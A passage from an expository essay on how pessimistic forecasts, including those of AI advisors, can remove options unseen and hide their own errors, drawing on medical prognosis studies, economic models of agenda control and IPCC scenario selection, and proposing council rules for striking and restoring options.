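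Even a correct rejection can go out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a lower chance for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to help them, the hospital won't notice, because it no longer gives them the treatment.

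### A harmful model whose record improves

The advisor with the 100 options was wrong from the start. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also do harm when it fits past data well.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly gives better odds to patients with slow-growing tumours, so the hospital now treats only them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps and now gives it only to patients who don't benefit.

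Some invented figures show what happens to the model's record. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if treated | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors if untreated | 60 | 20 |
| Survivors before the model | 60 | 40 |
| Survivors after the model | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more people die within six months. Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen person who died. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients the model expected to do badly now do even worse.

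van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC after release is at least as high as before. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, since a model that changes nothing also qualifies.

If a hospital adopts a rule of treating patients whose forecasts are good, the model will be self-fulfilling as long as the treatment makes no group worse. The model is harmful if the rule takes treatment away from a group that benefited from it or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was before release, so high accuracy on past data doesn't rule out either problem.

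The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the treatment, the outcome and the single feature the model uses to sort patients are all yes-or-no. Before the hospital starts using the model, it treats everyone or no one. Afterwards it uses a threshold to choose which of the two groups to treat, and the mix of patients stays the same. In simulations of this case, some models were harmful and self-fulfilling even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

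Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so someone who knows the old policy can work out from the AUC whether the model did harm. For a hospital that treats patients with good forecasts, the results are:

| Policy before the model | AUC after release | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Higher | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Lower | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Higher | Beneficial |
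| Treat no one | Lower | Harmful |

All four verdicts reverse if the hospital treats patients with bad forecasts, as doctors do when they give cholesterol drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for past harm from a model that a hospital released without proper testing. They don't recommend it for approving new models.

A feasibility forecast usually works like the radiotherapy rule, because councils give agenda time and staff to the options with good prospects. If a council used to debate every proposal and now debates only the favoured ones, a better accuracy record after the change should worry an auditor. The forecasts may look more accurate because options rated unlikely to succeed now fail for lack of debate. Real councils never debated every proposal, so a better record is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove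 harm.

Regulators may miss the problem too. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency ask in their guidance for monitoring after release, but mostly of predictive performance.

### Calibration before and after release

Checking calibration would have revealed the harm to the radiotherapy patients. Based on the old data, the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for people with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive.

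van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after release, then for each group either the hospital treats people as it did before, or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

That goes a little too far, because the proof considers only one outcome. Suppose the hospital had stopped treating the patients with slow-growing tumours instead. Sixty of them would still have survived, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. An advisor that removes truly hopeless options is useful in the same way. But a supplier can't use calibration before and after release as evidence that its advisor improved results, because under the assumptions of the proof, that record means results stayed the same.

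Retraining the model on the new data removes the warning. The model then predicts a 20% chance for patients with fast-growing tumours, and that figure stays correct because of the hospital's own policy.

### Why a learning advisor stops exploring

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) studies what happens when this kind of learning continues indefinitely. In its mathematical model, every firm in a market lets an AI agent choose its strategy. The agent has a catalogue of strategies, possibly trillions, and a set of competing theories about what each would earn. In every period, it picks the strategy with the highest expected profit over a fixed number of future periods, observes the result and updates its beliefs. It sees no results for the strategies it didn't pick.

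Neshenko and Ryall prove that the market almost surely settles, after some finite time, into something very close to a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's choice is the best one according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts closely match what it goes on to observe. But its beliefs about strategies it has never tried can stay wrong permanently. Agents stop experimenting because they estimate that another experiment isn't worthwhile, and the councils dropped the 100 options for the same reason. Agents can stop long before they have tried every strategy in their catalogues, so a longer list of options offers little protection.

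*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* gives an example with two firms. The price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each agent can choose low, medium or high output (22.5, 30 or 45 units) and initially expects profits of 837, 778 and 534, so both choose low. The agents see the true price of 55 nine times out of ten, with random error the rest of the time, and their profit averages about 959. Because neither firm tries medium output, the estimate for it stays at 778, although a firm that switched to it while its rival stayed put would average 1,080.

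Both firms benefit from the mistake, since each would average only 882 if both switched to medium output. Customers would gain from the switch because the price would fall from 55 to 40. So an advisor's client may be content with a wrong belief about an untried option even though that belief harms other people.

A person can restart the learning by adding a strategy that was not in the catalogue. The agent then has to form new estimates, rivals' agents may see results they had no category for, and the market eventually settles again, possibly in a better state. The proof does not guarantee an improvement, or that the agents will return to strategies they had rejected. Similarly, adding a car-free weekday to the advisor's list might not bring the congestion charge back into consideration, since the charge is already on the list with a 10% forecast.

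Managers may also prefer not to add anything. In the model, a manager looks for a new, cheaper strategy only if:

η × δ^d × (2ω − 1) × s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η × (1 − δ^d) × V

The left side is the expected gain, which depends on the chance of finding a better strategy (η), the saving per period (s), the discount factor (δ), the number of periods the agents need to relearn (d) and the chance that the market returns to its comfortable state instead of turning fiercely competitive (ω). The right side adds up the cost of the search (K), the cost of disruption (φ) and the profits forgone during relearning. V is the present value of carrying on as before.

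Suppose η is 0.5, δ is 0.9, d is 2, ω is 0.8, s is 10, K is 10 and φ is 5. The expected gain is 24.3. For a firm that earns 100 per period, V is 1,000 and the right side is 110, so its manager keeps the current strategy. For a firm that earns 5 per period, V is 50 and the right side is 19.75, so its manager tries another. A manager therefore has less reason to find out whether another strategy would earn more when the current one already earns a lot.

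The formula probably overstates managers' reluctance, because it treats a firm that finds a new strategy as earning nothing while its agent relearns, and then subtracts a disruption cost as well. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that only people can add new options, and they leave open how long that will remain true. The lock-in doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes from misjudged options already in the catalogue. It also isn't unique to AI. Neshenko and Ryall cite earlier work by Repenning and Sterman, in which human managers who learn only from what they do invest too little in improving their processes.

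All this is theory, with no data from real firms, but it suggests two signs an auditor can look for in a settled market. Forecasts for the strategies in use look excellent, and first-time trials of other strategies become rare.

### Coma patients whose treatment continued

The theory shows that mistaken rejections can stay hidden, but not how often they occur. Some of the best evidence on that comes from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

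Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, call a forecast of a poor outcome "transformative" if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment, and "operative" if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Either way, the doctors see a patient who died after a forecast of a poor outcome. But doctors soon discover a wrong forecast that a patient will do well, because treatment continues and the patient doesn't recover.

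An older test's errors can make a new test look more accurate than it is. Even if researchers hide the new test's results from the treating doctors, an older test may wrongly lead those doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction for any new test that agreed with the older one. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the results from the treating doctors. Continuing treatment for everyone would show which predictions were right, but it could leave some patients in the condition their families wanted to spare them.

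One alternative is to ask experts what would have happened. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, had 38 specialists review the cases of 1,431 patients who died at one US centre. These patients died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or after their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Three or four specialists discussed each case and then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive. In 63.8% of cases, at least one specialist estimated the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did.

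The result depends heavily on the threshold. At least one specialist estimated a 10% or higher chance of recovery in 14.2% of cases, but all of them did so in only 18 of 1,431 cases. The typical estimate was below 1%. The specialists had also trained in a system where pessimistic forecasts are seldom tested, so their estimates may be too pessimistic. They did give high chances in 30 cases where the patient had recovered but they didn't know it.

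*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) observed outcomes directly in 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst, and 68 had died or were more seriously disabled.

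Doctors had looked for four signs of severe brain damage. A false positive is a patient who showed the sign and still had a good outcome. The table gives false positives out of all tested patients with a good outcome, using the latest result available in each period.

| Sign | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil and corneal reflexes absent | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
| Very abnormal brain waves (EEG) | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
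| No response in the brain's cortex to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| Very high blood level of a protein that injured nerve cells release | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

Combinations of signs predicted outcomes better than single signs. Of the 15 patients with two or more signs in the first week, one had a good outcome, and that patient had none of the signs by the second week. None of the 16 patients with two or more signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

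This partly vindicates the doctors' forecasts. When several signs agreed and doctors checked them again in the second week, the pessimistic forecasts were right every time. Goetze and colleagues note that pairs of signs gave the same result in two other groups of patients, one in South Korea and one in Italy, whose outcomes were much less distorted by early withdrawal.

None of the 16 patients recovered, but with a sample that small, the true recovery rate could be as high as 21% at the usual 95% confidence level. Two or more signs identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly. The doctors also knew the test results, so a poor forecast could have led them to provide less intensive care later. The study did not systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment.

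The largest doubt concerns the patients left out. Of the 149 who qualified for the study, the researchers excluded 39 because doctors had withdrawn life support early, and lost track of another nine. Those 39 are the patients whose forecasts could have been self-fulfilling. Goetze and colleagues found that they looked at least as badly injured as the included patients who had poor outcomes. The nerve response was absent in 48% of the excluded patients, compared with 7% of included patients with poor outcomes and none with good outcomes. A statistical model fitted to the 101 patients who stayed in gave at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome to 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

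That is reassuring if the signs mean the same thing in both groups, but nobody observed how the excluded patients would have fared with more time. The model gave one of them, aged 36, only a 20% chance of a poor outcome. Goetze and colleagues think serious illness elsewhere in the body explains the decision in that case, although they had no record of the reasons.

The German results are compatible with those of Elmer and colleagues because the forecasts were different. Doctors at the US centre who withdrew life support because of a poor neurological forecast typically did so about 76 hours after the arrest. The German forecasts were most reliable in the second week. Using the first result instead of the latest one within 14 days raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 10% for brain waves and from 3% to 18% for reflexes. A pessimistic forecast can therefore be almost always right when it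 is based on several signs that doctors have rechecked, but much less reliable when it depends on one early sign. If an AI advisor gives an option a 10% chance of success without explaining the basis, the reader can't tell which kind of forecast it is.

Researchers have suggested ways to score forecasts when some outcomes are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model against the real outcome for coma patients whose outcome is clear, and against experts' estimates for those whose treatment hid it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a learning system should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop the system from treating its own rejections as proof, but would leave it with less to learn from. Neither method recovers the missing outcomes.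 A council could at least record the options it dropped separately, and calculate the advisor's score only from the options it tried.

### A 5% forecast that did not stop the work

Sometimes a pessimistic forecast gets a fair test because the people doing the work carry on regardless. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven math problems the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for each.

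By 19 November, Alexander had already listed this forecast among the forecasters' failures. The next day, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. He had found the proof with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

The 5% forecast therefore received a quadratic score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible. If mathematicians and AI companies had read 5% as a reason not to try, and nobody had solved any of the problems that year, the same forecast would have scored 0.0025.

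One miss doesn't show that 5% was unreasonable, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. This miss carries more weight because, as Alexander reports, top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Anyone can see that bias in their record because AI companies kept building regardless of the forecasts.

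## Deciding who controls the shortlist

Mathematicians and AI companies could ignore the 5% forecast because they didn't need anybody's permission to try, but councillors can't vote for a congestion charge unless somebody puts it in front of them. Whoever does that has agenda-setting power, which means they can influence the outcome by choosing what people get to decide.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this power in their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power". They pointed out that powerful people may never need to win a vote if they can confine debate to "safe" issues, and they called this nondecision-making. Many of their colleagues measured power by who won actual decisions. According to SLCC Pressbooks, Bachrach and Baratz wanted researchers to start with the "mobilization of bias", the values and myths that dominate a political system, and only then turn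 to formal decisions. If everyone at the town hall assumes that drivers would revolt, no officer estimates the cost of a congestion charge and no councillor has to vote it down.

In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Debnam objected that the idea of nondecisions was suggestive but had not become a useful tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. Evidence about an issue that never came up is hard to gather, because an outsider can't easily tell whether somebody suppressed it or nobody cared. An AI advisor may make this easier, because its transcript can show when an option was labeled "unrealistic" and what the officer did next.

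### Removing one option can pick the winner

Suppose a committee has three blocs of equal size, which rank the options as follows:

- Bloc 1: congestion charge, then dearer parking, then bus lanes
- Bloc 2: dearer parking, then bus lanes, then congestion charge
- Bloc 3: bus lanes, then congestion charge, then dearer parking

In two-way votes, the charge beats parking, parking beats bus lanes, and bus lanes beat the charge, each time by two blocs to one, so no option beats both of the others. If a forecast removes one option before the meeting, it also determines which of the other two wins.

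| Option removed | Winner | Blocs that preferred the removed option to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | Dearer parking | 1 and 3 |
| Dearer parking | Bus lanes | 1 and 2 |
| Bus lanes | Congestion charge | 2 and 3 |

Whichever option the forecast removes, two thirds of the committee would have preferred it to the winner. The table also shows that someone who wants the charge to win can make it win with an unfavourable forecast for bus lanes, without exaggerating the charge's prospects. An auditor who checked only the forecast for the charge would find nothing wrong.

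Cycles like this are unusual. If three voters each ranked three options at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Without a cycle or a tie, one option beats each of the others. If the committee votes on two options at a time, a forecast then changes the result only if it removes that option.

In the 1970s, the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a different kind of control, in which one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Suppose eleven councillors vote on the size of a daily charge. The current charge is £0, and the officer making the proposal wants £10. The middle councillor wants £4, five of her colleagues want less and five want more. If anyone could propose an amendment, £4 would beat every other figure.

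If only the officer can make a proposal, the middle councillor compares it with £0. A charge of £8 is £4 too high for her and £0 is £4 too low, so she dislikes them equally. The officer can therefore pass any charge up to £8, assuming she votes yes when indifferent. The five councillors who want more than £4 also prefer £8 to nothing, which makes a majority of six.

The proposer gets more when the alternative is worse. If the city already had a £3 charge, the officer could raise it only to £5. If the advisor forecast that the government would fine the city for doing nothing, and the middle councillor disliked the fine as much as a £10 charge, the officer could get the full £10.

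A feasibility forecast can also create the take-it-or-leave-it choice. If the advisor reports that a compromise charge of £4 could never pay for its own cameras, the committee is left with £0 and £8. The officer's advantage shrinks if councillors can reject £8 and expect a better offer next month.

With a single issue, such as the size of a fee, open amendments lead to the middle councillor's £4. With two or more issues, such as the size of the fee and the area it covers, there is usually no policy that beats all the others. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that, when there is none, a person who controls the order of proposals can lead a majority from any policy to any other.

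Suppose the three blocs are voting, the charge is already in force, and the officer wants to replace it with more expensive parking, which would lose a direct vote against the charge. The officer can get the parking option through by holding two votes in order. Bus lanes beat the charge in the first, and parking beats bus lanes in the second.

McKelvey's theorem assumes that people judge each policy by its distance from their ideal, and that they vote for whichever of two options they prefer without looking ahead. The person controlling the agenda must know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, whatever their content. Real committees have limited time, and a councillor in bloc 3 who sees where the votes are heading can vote to keep the charge. But an AI advisor could make part of the controller's task easier by quickly estimating eleven people's preferences and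 drafting twenty variants of a policy.

### When the decider doesn't know what is missing

The councillors choosing between £0 and £8 at least know that £4 exists. In *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, Auster and Pavoni (2024) study a decision-maker who has never heard of some options and an informed agent who chooses which of them to reveal.

One of their examples is a procurement manager, and invented figures show how he can gain. For each job, the manager's preferred spending is equally likely to be any sum from £0 to £100,000. His head of department always prefers to spend £10,000 less, but only he can see what the job needs, so she gives him a list of products he may buy. If she knew every product on the market, her best rule would be a cap of £80,000. When he wants to spend more than that, he wants £90,000 on average, so she wants £80,000 on average.

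The manager does best if he never mentions products costing between about £72,000 and £88,000. The head wants a limit of £80,000, and the nearest products she knows of are equally far from it. The model resolves such ties in the manager's favour, so she approves the £88,000 product as well as everything up to £72,000. She would have refused the £88,000 product if she had known about the ones in between. The manager's loss, measured as the average squared gap between actual spending and the spending he prefers, falls by about two thirds, while the head's loss, measured the same way against her own preference, rises by about 10%.

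So the manager reveals the extreme products and hides the moderate ones. If he and the head disagreed by £20,000 instead of £10,000, he would hide a range twice as wide. Auster and Pavoni report a similar pattern in a survey of about 1,400 Italian investors. Those who knew less about finance said they had been offered fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. The investors described the offers themselves, so some of the less knowledgeable ones may have failed to notice the moderate products.

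The head can protect herself without a complete list. If she knows of a product at £80,000, the manager gains nothing by hiding others, so he reveals the whole range. If she knows of one at £83,000, he can hide only those between £77,000 and £83,000. Any search for missing options should therefore start with moderate versions of the listed ones, such as a smaller charging zone or a charge that applies only at rush hour.

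Bias does less harm when the decider knows every option. In a 1982 model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, a biased adviser speaks to a listener who knows how biased he is and can choose any action. Suppose the head knows every product and sets the spending herself after hearing from the manager. She expects him to exaggerate, so she can't believe an exact figure. At best, he can credibly tell her whether his preferred sum is above or below £30,000, and she then spends £55,000 or £5,000. He has no reason to lie, because £30,000 is midway between those sums and the truth gets him the one closer to what he wants. The head loses a lot of detail, but she still spends £40,000 on average, the same as if she could see every job's needs.

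The two models also differ in who makes the final choice, so awareness doesn't explain the whole contrast. Auster and Pavoni make a closer comparison with a head who can describe every possible product but isn't sure which are available. She would allow everything up to a cap, with no gap in the middle, so the manager couldn't use his gap to get the £88,000 product. He might still be able to raise the cap by keeping her uncertain.

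An officer can correct an advisor's figures in the same way. If she knows that the advisor puts the chances of untried measures at half what they should be, she can read its 10% as 20%. But she can't do this for a measure the advisor never mentions. The advisor can also omit a measure without having a motive like the manager's. It may leave out a rush-hour charge simply because few documents in its training data discuss one.

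### How carbon removal got onto the list and low growth did not

In climate policy, assumptions about cost and feasibility shaped the list of futures that governments considered. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, draws on scenarios from integrated assessment models. These computer models link energy, land use and the economy, and many calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target.

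*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes a September 2007 meeting where experts had to decide which pathway would be the lowest in a small set shared by climate modellers. One candidate limited the extra heating of the planet to 2.9 watts per square metre and the other to 2.6. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and even that group doubted that it was technically feasible. The pathway relied on growing fuel crops across huge areas, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a method known as BECCS that nobody had tested at anything like that scale.

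The climate scientists Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare, with others, argued that excluding the 2.6 pathway would itself prescribe policy, because it would keep that future out of scientific assessment and political debate. A committee then checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and four modelling teams produced their own versions, all of which needed BECCS. The pathway met the committee's criteria, so it joined the set.

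Meinshausen and Hare had a good argument against ruling out an option because its feasibility is in doubt. But Beck and Mahony point out that the committee checked whether the pathway was technically sound, whereas the IPCC's earlier scenarios had emphasised whether a future was socially plausible. The new pathway then helped convince governments that they could still limit warming to 2°C, and it informed the 2015 Paris Agreement.

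Beck and Mahony argue that the IPCC made a speculative technology respectable in this way and may have given it priority over deep, early cuts in emissions. A model that minimises cost will postpone expensive cuts if its assumptions include a cheaper way to remove the carbon later. Postponing cuts leaves more of the work to future generations and lets today's high-emitting countries do less. A few scenarios did reach 2°C with little or no carbon removal, but they cost substantially more.

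Laybourn, quoted in the Environmental Change Institute's *Scientists who popularized carbon capture have warning about it*, says that people used the results without knowing the assumptions and caveats. Beck and Mahony think the warnings get lost on the way to the people who use the results, rather than being kept secret by the modellers, who generally try to explain their models' weaknesses. However, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a senior IPCC scientist, conceded that the panel's 2014 report had included carbon removal "not in a fully transparent way".

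Over the same period, the models left out futures in which economies stop growing. Keyßer and Lenzen (2021), in *1.5 °C degrowth scenarios suggest the need for new mitigation pathways*, found that none of the 222 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C had a shrinking world economy. Cointe and Pottier, in *Understanding why degrowth is absent from mitigation scenarios*, examined two of the models and concluded that both could have handled such scenarios, so the omission was not for technical reasons. The modelling teams had coordinated their work around growth, which they treated as a "natural" driver rather than something policy might change. Cost calculations also disfavoured low growth, because they count any fall in output as a cost.

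Keyßer and Lenzen built a much simpler model to see what the omission might have hidden. They compared a "degrowth" scenario, in which world output shrinks by about 0.5% a year until 2040, with one that has typical IPCC energy use and in which output grows by 2.3% a year. Both have a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C by 2100 and need about the same carbon removal and storage, 143 and 144 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Renewable energy has to expand 25-fold between 2019 and 2050 in the degrowth scenario and 52-fold in the growth scenario.

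Keyßer and Lenzen admit that degrowth faces enormous political barriers. Their model also leaves out money, finance and the effect of energy shortages on growth, so some of their scenarios may be impossible. Keyßer told The New Republic that they were not calling degrowth the most feasible route, only saying that "we haven't actually considered this way at all".

Keyßer and Lenzen describe the omission as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Researchers judge low growth politically infeasible and don't study it, so it stays on the margins of public debate. Little then changes in society, and low growth looks even less feasible to the next group of researchers. The argument is plausible, but it has the same weakness as Bachrach and Baratz's, because voters might have rejected low growth however much researchers had modelled it.

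*Guided Exploration*, Scenario Compass' guide to a public database of climate scenarios, answers at least part of the criticism. It says that a scenario "is not a prediction" and compares modellers to a cartographer who draws the terrain without predicting which way the traveller will go. This is a fair defence of any single scenario, but the critics were objecting to the absence of pathways that nobody had modelled. The guide concedes much of this point by describing the collection as whatever modelling teams chose to submit and warning that a type of scenario can be common in it without being likely.

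Another, more practical defence is that the cost and feasibility of pathways with large social changes are difficult to evaluate, as Fujimori, Sukuman and colleagues (2026) note in *Transient reliance on carbon removal and storage in long-term energy system transitions*. Kikstra, in *Downscaling down under*, agrees that nobody has yet put figures on the social and institutional obstacles to low growth, but adds that modellers don't have to follow the standard growth paths. The difficulty may explain why modellers avoided low growth, but BECCS was also difficult to evaluate, and they gave it a large role before anyone knew whether it would work at scale.

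Practice has changed since then. Degrowth first appeared in the IPCC's main reports on both adaptation and emissions cuts in 2022, according to CLICCS's *The Implications of Degrowth Scenarios for the Plausibility of Climate Futures*. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* sets out the call for scenarios for the next assessment, which specifically invites scenarios that depart from current trends or explore equity. The organisers promise not to exclude any scenario from the database, although they may flag one as unfit for a particular use. The IPCC's authors still decide which scenarios appear in the report. For the quantitative part, they want scenarios from formal models, which favours options that are easy to model.

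The database's feasibility checks now tend to count against carbon removal. When users keep only the 1.5°C scenarios that pass its default feasibility and sustainability tests, the remaining scenarios rely much less on speculative carbon removal. They cut emissions faster over the next 25 years and depend on changes in demand, such as lower energy use.

The range of futures is still narrow. Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025*, report that most scenarios rest on two of the five standard storylines about society. Four of the seven new scenarios released for climate models in 2026 assume that current social and economic trends broadly continue. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, every scenario in this new set that limits warming relies heavily on carbon removal, from 655 to 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150.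 The higher figure equals about 60 years of emissions at today's rate.

Part of this reliance is now hard to avoid, because emissions have kept rising and temperatures will not fall unless somebody removes carbon dioxide from the air. No one can establish whether governments would have cut emissions sooner if the 2007 meeting had chosen the 2.9 pathway. They might equally have given up on 2°C.

### Is a prediction an exercise of power?

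Critics of climate scenarios mostly describe unplanned influence. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more hostile argument about AI in her book *Prophecy* (2026). According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, forecasts are rarely neutral descriptions, and today's algorithms work much like ancient oracles, as instruments of authority that can hide who is responsible. Penguin Random House's page for the book goes further and describes the main promise of prediction as domination over others.

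Véliz is mainly concerned with predictions about people, which companies use to decide who gets a loan, a job or a flat. A bank that refuses a loan has made a choice, but if it says that the applicant would probably default, the refusal looks like a fact about the applicant. These predictions also require personal data, which gives companies a reason to watch people. In a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, Véliz calls surveillance and prediction "partners in crime in the struggle for power".

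One reply is that people can check a forecast against what happens, which they can't do with a bare command. If a bank gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default and 150 of them default, anyone with the records can show that its forecasts were too optimistic. People without much power can use forecasts too. For example, clean-air campaigners could publish their own estimate of the congestion charge's chances and challenge the officer to explain the difference.

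The reply holds for the borrowers but not for the applicants the bank turned away. As with the jailed defendants, there is no result to check, so a forecast is about as hard for those applicants to challenge as an order. Véliz's argument is strongest where a forecast removes a person or an option from consideration, as the 10% forecast did with the congestion charge, and weaker where people go on to test the forecast.

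### Rules for striking and restoring options

A council can limit this power by deciding in advance who may strike an option, on what grounds, and who can restore it. The rules used by the IAMC, a consortium of modelling teams, are a useful starting point because they separate three grounds for marking a scenario. A scenario fails outright if it contradicts data about past years, because it has become impossible. If it needs unusually fast growth in some technology, it gets a "medium" or "high" feasibility flag, which means it would be difficult but not strictly impossible. A separate flag covers scenarios that are undesirable because they would cause other harm, such as damage to ecosystems.

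The Scenario Compass Initiative's database keeps scenarios even when they fail its checks. Its *Methodology* explains that, by default, the database hides scenarios that contradict past data, but users can bring them back into view. An expert panel reviews the feasibility and sustainability assessments every year, and users can set their own thresholds.

A council could adapt these rules as follows:

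| Reason for dropping an option | Who may drop it | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| It is illegal or physically impossible | The officer, with a written reason | Anyone who shows that the reason is wrong |
| It has a low feasibility forecast | The committee; the advisor may only attach the figure and its basis | Any two councillors, without having to show that it could pass |
| It would have bad effects | The committee, after a debate | The committee |
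| The agenda has no room for it | The officer, who puts it on a published reserve list | The committee, by swapping it for another item |

Under these rules the congestion charge would have reached the committee with "10%" beside it, or gone onto the reserve list, where councillors could have seen it. The rule for low forecasts matters most, because a councillor who had to prove that the charge could pass before restoring it would need the costing that nobody had prepared. The threshold of two councillors is a compromise that stops one enthusiast from filling every agenda without requiring the charge to have majority support before it is discussed.

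The right to restore an option should extend to changed versions of it. Otherwise, an officer could propose an £8 charge and leave the committee no way to vote on £4. The committee should also set the order of votes before it knows which options are on the shortlist, so that nobody can choose an order that favours one option.

New options will sometimes turn up after the committee has agreed its shortlist, and it is usually worth letting the advisor or the officer propose them. Auster and Pavoni show that, under certain conditions, a decider gains by agreeing to consider late proposals if what the agent revealed at the start stays the same. But an agent who knows he can propose options later has less reason to reveal them all at the start. A council could reduce that temptation by asking why each late option was missing from the original list.

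If the AI system can also carry out decisions, such as by placing orders for a transport department, it matters too whether its permissions list permitted actions or forbidden ones. Auster and Pavoni compare the two approaches. An agent that may take only listed actions has a reason to reveal new options, because it needs approval to use them. If it may do anything not forbidden, mentioning an option can only lead to a ban.

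## Listing options before asking for forecasts

The rules for striking and restoring options protect only options that somebody has listed. Nobody has proposed the car-free weekday, so it isn't on the council's reserve list and no councillor can ask for it back. The council can reduce this risk by having people finish listing options before anyone asks for a forecast.

| Step | Who does it | What they write | What they don't see yet |
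|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each officer and councillor involved, working alone | The aims of the decision, then every option they can think of | Anyone else's list |
| 2 | The advisor | More options, with a sentence on how each would work | Any request for odds or a ranking |
| 3 | A second source, independent of the advisor | More options again | The list so far |
| 4 | The advisor | A forecast for every option on the combined list, with reasons | The committee's own ratings |
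| 5 | The officer | A shortlist, and a public list of everything she dropped | |

The officer should ask the advisor for "ways to cut traffic" and leave out the word "realistic". If the advisor gives no odds at this stage, nobody can rule out an option because its odds are low while the list is still growing.

### Why people need help to see what is missing

People are poor at noticing gaps in a list, even when they are told it is probably incomplete. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure into its possible causes. College students saw a tree for a car that won't start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each cause. The full tree had six named causes and a line for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six causes missing and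 read in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover everything.

Students who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing causes' share to "all other problems". They moved only a small part of it.

| Who saw which tree | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | |
| 29 students, no starter, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
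| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics, no starter, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, but they did a little better than that description suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error and still didn't correct fully.

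An officer who reads five traffic measures will therefore tend to think they cover most of what the city could do, and a closing line such as "other options exist" is unlikely to change her mind. The experiment was about causes of a fault rather than options for a decision, so the size of the effect may differ.

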